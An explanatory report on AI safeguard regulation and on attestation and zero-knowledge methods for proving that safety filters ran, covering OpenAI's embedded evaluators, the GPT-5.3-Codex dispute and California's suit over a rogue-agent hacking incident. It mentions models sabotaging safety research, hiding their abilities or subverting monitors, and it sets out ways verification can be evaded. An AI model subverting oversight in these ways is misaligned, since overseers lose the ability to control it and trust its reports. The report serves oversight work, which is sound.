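| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | Four outside organisations | Models, code, data, monitoring systems and staff | Yes, in training and internal use | Published findings, with redactions |

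The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Companies may sign the Code of Practice to show that they comply. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, turned the Code's requirements into a sample policy in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). Under this policy, a developer gives independent evaluators its most capable model versions, including ones with minimal safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, an existing one. The developer also repeats its full assessment of its most capable models on the market at least every six months, with some exceptions.

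Evaluators need a version of a model with minimal safeguards to measure how dangerous the model is, because refusals would hide its abilities. But testing that version doesn't show whether the deployed filter works, so evaluators would also have to attack the version that customers use.

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks, document their safeguards, publish a report before releasing a model and tell the state about critical incidents. It also protects whistleblowers. Developers must follow their own frameworks and may not make misleading statements about doing so, but the law does not prescribe particular safeguards.

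SB 53 gives developers an incentive to avoid precise promises, which could make their policies vaguer unless regulators or customers insist on precision. If a developer promises a classifier that catches 95% of a stated set of attacks, an official can check the promise and fine the company for missing the figure, whereas a promise of "appropriate" monitoring is much harder to break.

OpenAI has asked California for both looser and stricter rules. In 2025, while the bill was under negotiation, it asked the state to treat companies as compliant if they had signed certain federal or international agreements (Fortune, 2025). In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, it asked the state to strengthen the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its request for mandatory monitoring of models "under training or evaluation" for behaviour that could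 breach another organisation's security.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and will also require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal law similar to Illinois's SB 315. The plan, discussed in commentary quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, would make evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation mandatory for the most capable models but would not let the centre block them. It would also override state laws on the same risks, so California could lose its power to enforce developers' frameworks even if the federal replacement were weaker.

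Members of Congress are discussing independent security audits for the most powerful models, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The US government has already used export controls to take Fable 5 off the market, so a power to block releases would not be entirely new in practice.

The White House accord, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on September 29, 2026, covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, so a company that ignores it faces bad publicity but no legal penalty under the accord.

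### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators inside the company the same access as employees. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings.

OpenAI says the evaluators may get access to unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may talk to the engineers responsible, depending on what each evaluation needs. This is much more access than an ordinary red-teamer gets. However, Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge because employees get more. OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention the earlier pledge.

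Apollo plans to have six people work inside OpenAI for four months, so a November start would take the project into March 2027. The team will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting safeguards, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Goodfire will use models' internal activity mainly to monitor and debug training runs.

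The first assessments cover safeguards during training and internal use. They therefore do not focus on the filters that stop customers from getting weapons advice, although OpenAI's policy relies heavily on those filters. OpenAI's September plan was broader and, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*, included the critical safeguards on released models, dangerous capabilities and investigations of serious incidents.

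Apollo has negotiated fairly strong publication rights. It will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may also explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. The weakest term is that Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

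That term could matter a lot, because employees may know about problems that tests do not measure. David Robinson, who led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major releases, resigned from OpenAI in 2026. In an essay that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that in three and a half years he had never, as far as he knew, met a colleague with experience of making aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He thinks reformers need to consider the companies' culture as well as specific rules. Evaluators might notice the same problem after a few weeks of conversations, but Apollo could have trouble publishing that finding without OpenAI's cooperation.

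An evaluator who reads a filter's code still has to establish that the same code runs on customers' requests. Attestation, a signed statement from the hardware, might help show this.

Most testing still happens without this kind of access. Business Standard reported in November that companies still did much of it internally. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. It could make the results easier to compare, but it would be an industry organisation judging its own members.

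### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, soon accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required, which would also violate SB 53.

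The allegation concerned safeguards against the model itself deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The Midas Project said the framework required these safeguards for any model with High cyber capability. The allegation did not concern the model's safeguards against malicious users, which OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes as including refusal training and classifiers that sent high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2.

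OpenAI replied that it needed them only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the wording in the system card published with the model. OpenAI concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this.

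The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not be sure, because one of its earlier, less advanced models already led public tests of autonomous work. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI's staff may always have intended this reading, but the company handled uncertainty inconsistently. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability, yet treated it as lacking long-range autonomy even though it could not definitively rule out that autonomy either. Because OpenAI published the narrower reading alongside the model, outsiders had no chance to object before the release.

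The California attorney general's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The office does not appear to have announced any finding on the allegation by December 2026, so whether OpenAI broke the law remains unsettled.

### Missing risk tiers and a lawsuit

The Midas Project made another, more easily checked allegation in September. In May, OpenAI had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices meet the new laws. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, report that the framework commits OpenAI to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and Astra contained no such tiers.

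OpenAI said it was confident it complied with SB 53, and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. It did assess these models under that framework, but the Midas Project points out that the framework has no category for loss of control. OpenAI therefore did not explain the missing tiers in its reply. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also says that it and the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell which promises are legally binding.

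Critics had also questioned whether OpenAI recognised in time that its models had reached a threshold, which matters because a law that enforces a developer's promises has little effect if the developer alone decides when they apply. After the Hugging Face attack in July, Calvin and the Midas Project's founder told Fortune (2026) that at least one of the models involved seemed to meet the framework's definition of Critical cyber capability, a level that requires safeguards before development continues. By September, OpenAI had designated another model, Astra, as Critical.

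California sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face attack. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices, and mentions neither SB 53 nor GPT-5.3-Codex. The state says OpenAI's assurances about safety misled the public. If a court agrees, officials could also use consumer law to enforce safety promises and to act against misleading statements made outside a formal framework.

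The fines may matter less than the other remedies. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* says the state wants $2,500 per violation. The attorney general counts at least 80 incidents, which would total at least $200,000 if each were one violation, though a court could count them differently. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state also wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up profits from the conduct. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found, and points to the technical and independent reports it has published.

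California's attorney general has legal powers that embedded evaluators lack, including the power to subpoena documents. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says he used that power in an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack and other cybersecurity incidents. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI responded with a little public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has tested that claim, but if it is true, even a state with subpoena power has so far struggled to find out how OpenAI's safeguards failed.

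## Cryptographic and hardware proof that a safeguard ran

A refusal shows that some safeguard intervened, but a chatbot's ordinary answer looks the same whether the filter cleared it or the company had switched the filter off. Anthropic reportedly left some contractors' chats unfiltered until April 2026, and neither the contractors nor a regulator with copies of the answers could have discovered this from the ordinary replies.

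An evaluator inside the company can read the filter's code, but can't watch every request. Two technologies could help verify that the filter ran on the requests the evaluator doesn't see. Some hardware can sign a statement about the program it is running, and some mathematical proofs can show that a given program produced a given result.

### Hashes, enclaves and attestation

A cryptographic hash is a short string that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the whole string, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. A company can therefore publish the hash of its classifier without revealing the classifier, and anyone who later gets a file can check whether it matches the published hash.

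A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. The program inside it, often called an enclave, runs in memory that the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. When the enclave starts, the hardware computes a hash of the loaded program, called a measurement. It can then issue an attestation, which contains the measurement and any data the program supplies. The hardware signs the attestation with a key that never leaves it, and the manufacturer publishes what others need to check the signature.

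The attestation identifies the program but doesn't show what it does. To find that out, someone has to read the source code, build it and confirm that the result's measurement matches the one in the attestation. If the code is secret, the attestation shows only that the same unknown program is still running.

### Proof-of-Guardrail, step by step

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) apply attestation directly to safeguards. They consider a developer who builds an AI agent, offers it to the public and claims to screen it with a well-known open-source filter. Users have only the developer's word for this, and the developer doesn't want to show them the agent's private instructions.

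The developer puts the filter inside a public wrapper program and loads the wrapper into an enclave, which measures it. Only then does the developer load the private agent, so the measurement doesn't depend on it. All the agent's messages pass through the wrapper. For a request $x$ and a response $r$, the wrapper computes a hash of both, and the hardware signs it together with the measurement $m$:

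$$d = \text{Hash}(x, r), \qquad \text{attestation} = \text{Sign}(m, d)$$

The user checks that the signature traces back to the hardware vendor, that $m$ matches the measurement of the public wrapper, and that $d$ matches the request and response the user has. The last check stops the developer from attaching a genuine attestation to a different answer.

The researchers built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They altered the filter's code 10 times, the attestation 100 times and the response 100 times, and the checks caught every change. These tests show that the components work together, but they didn't include an attack on the hardware.

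Generating responses and running the filters took 25% to 38% longer in the enclave. (The paper's summary gives an average of 34%, but its four measurements average 30%.) Each attestation added about 100 milliseconds, and the user's check took 5 milliseconds. The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as an ordinary one that could run the agent. The difference is about $1,600 a year, a small expense for a company but not for a hobbyist.

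A valid attestation does not measure the filter's accuracy. In the researchers' tests, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe content, and the attestation would have been equally valid for the 46% the filter missed. Because the filter is public, a dishonest developer can also test the agent's output against a private copy until misleading advice gets through. Jin and colleagues therefore warn that their system "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety".

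Another gap in the prototype is that Llama Guard did not run inside the enclave. The wrapper sent text to an outside service that ran the model, so the attestation covered the code that made the call but not the weights that produced the verdict. The paper leaves users to decide whether to trust such services. To prove that a particular classifier screened an answer, a developer would have to load the classifier's weights into the enclave and include them in what the hardware signs.

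### Attestable Audits

Frontier developers generally keep their classifiers secret, partly because an attacker with a copy could practise on it. Outsiders cannot inspect the classifier themselves, so they need a trustworthy test result for the exact version in use. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to produce such a result when the developer and the auditor don't trust each other.

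The auditor supplies a test program and a set of questions, both agreed with the regulator, and the developer supplies the model. Each party checks an attestation from the enclave, then encrypts its material so that only the enclave can open it. The auditor never sees the weights, and the developer never sees the questions, so it can't train the model to pass. The test program runs in the enclave and releases a single overall result.

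The hardware signs a statement that links the test result to the hashes of the model, test program and questions. That statement goes into a public log. When a user later sends a prompt, another enclave checks that the loaded model has the hash recorded in the log. The user gets the answer with an attestation that links the answer to the prompt, the model and the model's test result.

The prototype ran a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 500 prompts from each of three tests, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic chat. It ran on CPUs because Nitro Enclaves could not use GPUs.

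| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | Graphics chip, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| General-knowledge score | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

Using the enclave cost about 48 times as much as using a graphics chip. The paper's introduction gives a figure of 21.7, but that compares the graphics chip with processors outside the enclave. Most of the extra cost comes from the lack of a graphics chip, and Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on chips with built-in enclave support to cost as little as five times as much as normal use.

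The paper tested its design on a language model, but the design may suit filters better. When the paper appeared, chips with enclave support could not yet be combined to run one large model, whereas many classifiers fit on one chip. An auditor could send the enclave several thousand attacks and harmless requests, and the signed result would give the share of each that the classifier flags at its registered cut-off. The protocol lets a developer submit a compressed copy for testing instead of the full model, but compression could move scores across the cut-off, so the test would have to use the classifier exactly as deployed.

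### Proofs that need no special hardware

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri (2025), in *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, give the example of a person who proves that her income is below the $30,000 limit for a benefit without disclosing the income. Formally, the prover shows that it knows a secret $w$ for which

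$$C(x, w) = y$$

where $C$ is a computation that both sides know, $x$ is its public input and $y$ its public result. For a filter, $w$ would be the classifier's weights, $x$ would include the exchange, the cut-off and a published commitment to the weights, and $y$ would be the verdict "allowed". A commitment works much like a hash, in that it fixes the weights without showing them.

To build the proof, software rewrites the computation as additions and multiplications and encodes all the intermediate values in polynomials. The verifier then checks the polynomials at a few random points instead of repeating the computation. This works because two different polynomials of degree $n$ can agree at no more than $n$ points. If the verifier chooses from $q$ possible points, a false polynomial passes one check with a probability of at most $n/q$. For a degree of one trillion and $2^{124}$ possible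 points, this probability is less than one in $10^{25}$.

Producing the proof is the computationally demanding part. Three systems show researchers' progress, although they ran on different hardware. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an older system, zkLLM. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that runs on a single graphics chip. Anthropic built the third, FlashProve, with collaborators at two universities and a cryptography company, and released it in November 2026. Its figures come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

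| | zkLLM | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion, of which 17 billion are active per token |
| Proving time | 388 seconds for one inference | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens on average |
| Size of proof | 183 kB | 135 MiB | 18.8 MB |
| Time to check | 2.4 seconds | 19 seconds | 17 seconds |
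| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Yes |

Proving with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and proving with FlashProve takes about 72 to 94 times as much computing per chip. Anthropic warns that FlashProve's paper, its formally verified protocol and its working code may not match exactly. According to UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, no laboratory currently plans to deploy FlashProve.

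These systems also produce proofs for a slightly different model from the one customers use. Ordinary inference rounds its numbers, and the rounding depends on details such as how many requests the chip is processing together. A proof needs exact arithmetic, so researchers convert the model to whole numbers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 picks the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, by Ticong, reports that in FlashProve's case none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position. This should be a smaller problem for filters, because a classifier only has to put its score on the right side of the cut-off, while a chatbot's reply can diverge completely after one different token. A developer could also deploy the whole-number version of the classifier from the start.

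The computing needed to prove a filter's verdicts depends on how much computing the filter itself uses. The first Constitutional Classifiers added an estimated 23.7% to the computing needed to run Claude. With a 72-fold overhead, proving every verdict would take about $0.237 \times 72 \approx 17$ times as much computing as the chatbot itself. The newest version adds only about 1%, but it relies on a probe that reads Claude's internal activations. To show that those activations are genuine, Anthropic would have to prove the relevant part of Claude's own computation, so this filter would take some of the most computing to prove even though it takes the least to run.

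### Proving only a sample

A company could avoid most of this computation by generating proofs only for answers that a regulator picks at random. It would first have to commit to a full record of its exchanges, so that it could not replace unfavorable ones later.

However, a company can produce such a proof at any time. The proof shows what verdict the classifier gives on an exchange, and doesn't show that the classifier ran before the answer went out. A company that had switched its filter off could still prove that the filter would have allowed almost every sampled answer. It would be caught only if the sample included an answer that the filter would have blocked. If the filter flags 0.05% of traffic, the regulator needs a sample of $n$ answers, where

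$$1 - (1 - 0.0005)^n = 0.95 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \approx 6{,}000$$

Solberg estimates that a proof of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, so a check of 6,000 proofs would cost less than $400. But because Sable doesn't hide the weights, he estimates that a secret model would leak after about 20,000 proofs, or a little over three such checks. FlashProve largely avoids this problem because its proofs hide the weights and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests.

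*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a proof system that works with ordinary rounding and saves computing by checking only a few hundred randomly chosen pieces of the computation. This is a good way to catch a provider that secretly uses a cheaper model, because the fraud affects most of the pieces. At the default settings, though, detection isn't guaranteed even if a provider falsifies just under half of the computation. Faking a filter's verdict might require changing far less. If it changes 0.1% of the computation, 105 random samples miss the change about 90% of the time. The first version also excludes external classifiers unless the provider commits to them as separate models.

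### What providers sell

Customers can't yet buy proof that a filter ran, although filters are easy to buy. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of AI models, based on what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon documented in May 2026.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | What the four companies offered |
|---|---|---|
| Output filtering | Available now | All four, in different forms |
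| Attestation that a model ran in an enclave | Two to three years away | Enclaves for rent from Google and Amazon, but not in their services for calling AI models |
| Signed certificate for each answer | Five to ten years away | None; Anthropic and Google sign some of a model's intermediate reasoning |
| Zero-knowledge proof of inference | Five to ten years away | None |

Amazon sells a configurable filter, Google lets customers set a threshold for each category of harm, OpenAI offers a free classifier that customers can call themselves, and Anthropic applies its own rules on its servers. In each case, the customer must trust that the provider applies the filter as described.

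Ansari concludes that companies' product decisions hold up attestation more than missing technology does. This seems right for a separate classifier, but less so for a frontier model spread over many chips. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, and a second rater who checked seven of the 20 agreed on five. The ratings also predate FlashProve, which makes the estimate of five to ten years look a little pessimistic for proofs of occasional samples. A 70-fold overhead is still a good reason to expect a long wait for proofs of every answer.

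Interest is growing faster in proving a simpler claim, that a named version of a model is the one running. A report by FAR.AI, *AViD Workshop 2026*, calls such proof achievable with current methods and commercially useful, because customers could check whether an outside evaluation still applies. Enter.co's *FlashProve* suggests that a regulator could require proof that a company serves only approved models. A classifier is also a model, so the same methods could identify which version is in use, though neither the report's claim nor *FlashProve*'s suggestion covers filters.

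### How a regulator might check every answer

No regulator does this yet, but the existing parts could fit together. Suppose a law requires a company to screen every answer with a registered classifier.

1. The company registers one hash that covers the classifier's weights, its code, the cut-off and the action that follows a flag. An attested audit of that exact version shows that it catches at least the required share of attacks.
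2. The company runs the classifier in an enclave that also holds the only key for signing answers. An answer without a signature has not passed through the filter.
3. For answer number $i$, the enclave writes a record $e_i$ with the number, the verdict, the registered hash, and hashes of the request and the answer. It adds random data before hashing the texts, so that nobody can identify a short message by guessing. It then links the record to all earlier ones by computing $c_i = \text{Hash}(c_{i-1}, e_i)$.
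4. Every hour, the enclave sends the regulator an attestation that contains the latest $i$ and $c_i$. The company stores the records themselves.
5. At the end of the day, the regulator recomputes the chain. If the company has deleted or altered a record, the last value no longer matches.

An enclave has no permanent memory of its own, so without the hourly reports, the company could restart it from an earlier state and leave out the answers it had given since then.

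If the chain contains 998,000 records but the company billed customers for 1,000,000 answers, the regulator knows that 2,000 answers did not go through the enclave. If the company has also falsified its billing data, the regulator can open ordinary accounts and look for unsigned answers. When 0.2% of traffic skips the filter at random, a regulator who sends 1,500 test requests has a 95% chance of receiving at least one unsigned answer.

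Test accounts would not help if the company exempted only one favoured customer. The cryptography shows that every recorded answer passed through the filter, but it can't rule out a second copy of the model elsewhere. Customers are also less useful as witnesses here than in cases of model substitution, because someone who wants help with a weapon won't report an unsigned answer, whereas someone who pays for a premium model and gets a cheaper one has good reason to check the proof and complain. To detect unfiltered use of a second copy, the regulator would need an independent measure of how much computation the company's chips do, or inspectors with access to its data centres.

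### Honest attestations of a weak safeguard

A company could also formally comply with the scheme while weakening its filter, most easily by changing the cut-off. If the program reads the cut-off from a settings file after it starts, the measurement stays the same whether the value is 0.5 or 0.99. The registered hash therefore has to cover every setting that affects the verdict.

Exemptions cause a similar problem. Many developers now give vetted users looser filters and risky accounts stricter ones, so a company could leave the registered classifier unchanged but move thousands of customers onto the exempt list. The records would have to show which rules applied to each answer, and the regulator would have to track how many customers got the looser rules.

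A classifier can also be genuine and correctly configured but still work poorly. When its weights are secret, outsiders depend on the attested audit, which runs a fixed set of questions. Skilled testers who adapt their attacks find weaknesses that a fixed set misses. The developer could let them attack the registered version through its normal interface, and the attestation would at least show that customers get the version they tested. But a developer that retrains its classifier after each new jailbreak may register a new hash every week, which is too often for human testers to keep up, though automated audits could.

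Finally, attackers can defeat the hardware's protections. Schnabl and colleagues cite research on side channels, which reveal secrets through traces such as timing, on active attacks, and on memory aliasing, in which two addresses lead to the same physical memory. Anyone who extracted a signing key could falsely attest that a filter had run. The danger is greater here than in ordinary cloud computing, where enclaves protect a customer from the data centre's owner, because an AI company that runs its own data centre would have physical access and a motive to cheat.

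Manufacturers can revoke versions found to be faulty, so the regulator should reject attestations from outdated systems. It also has to consider who signs them, because if Google's own service attested to the filter on Gemini, the regulator would still be trusting the company it was checking. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several vendors, so that each party can choose which attestation to believe. But the developer then has to load its secret weights into every vendor's enclave, and a flaw in any one enclave could expose them.
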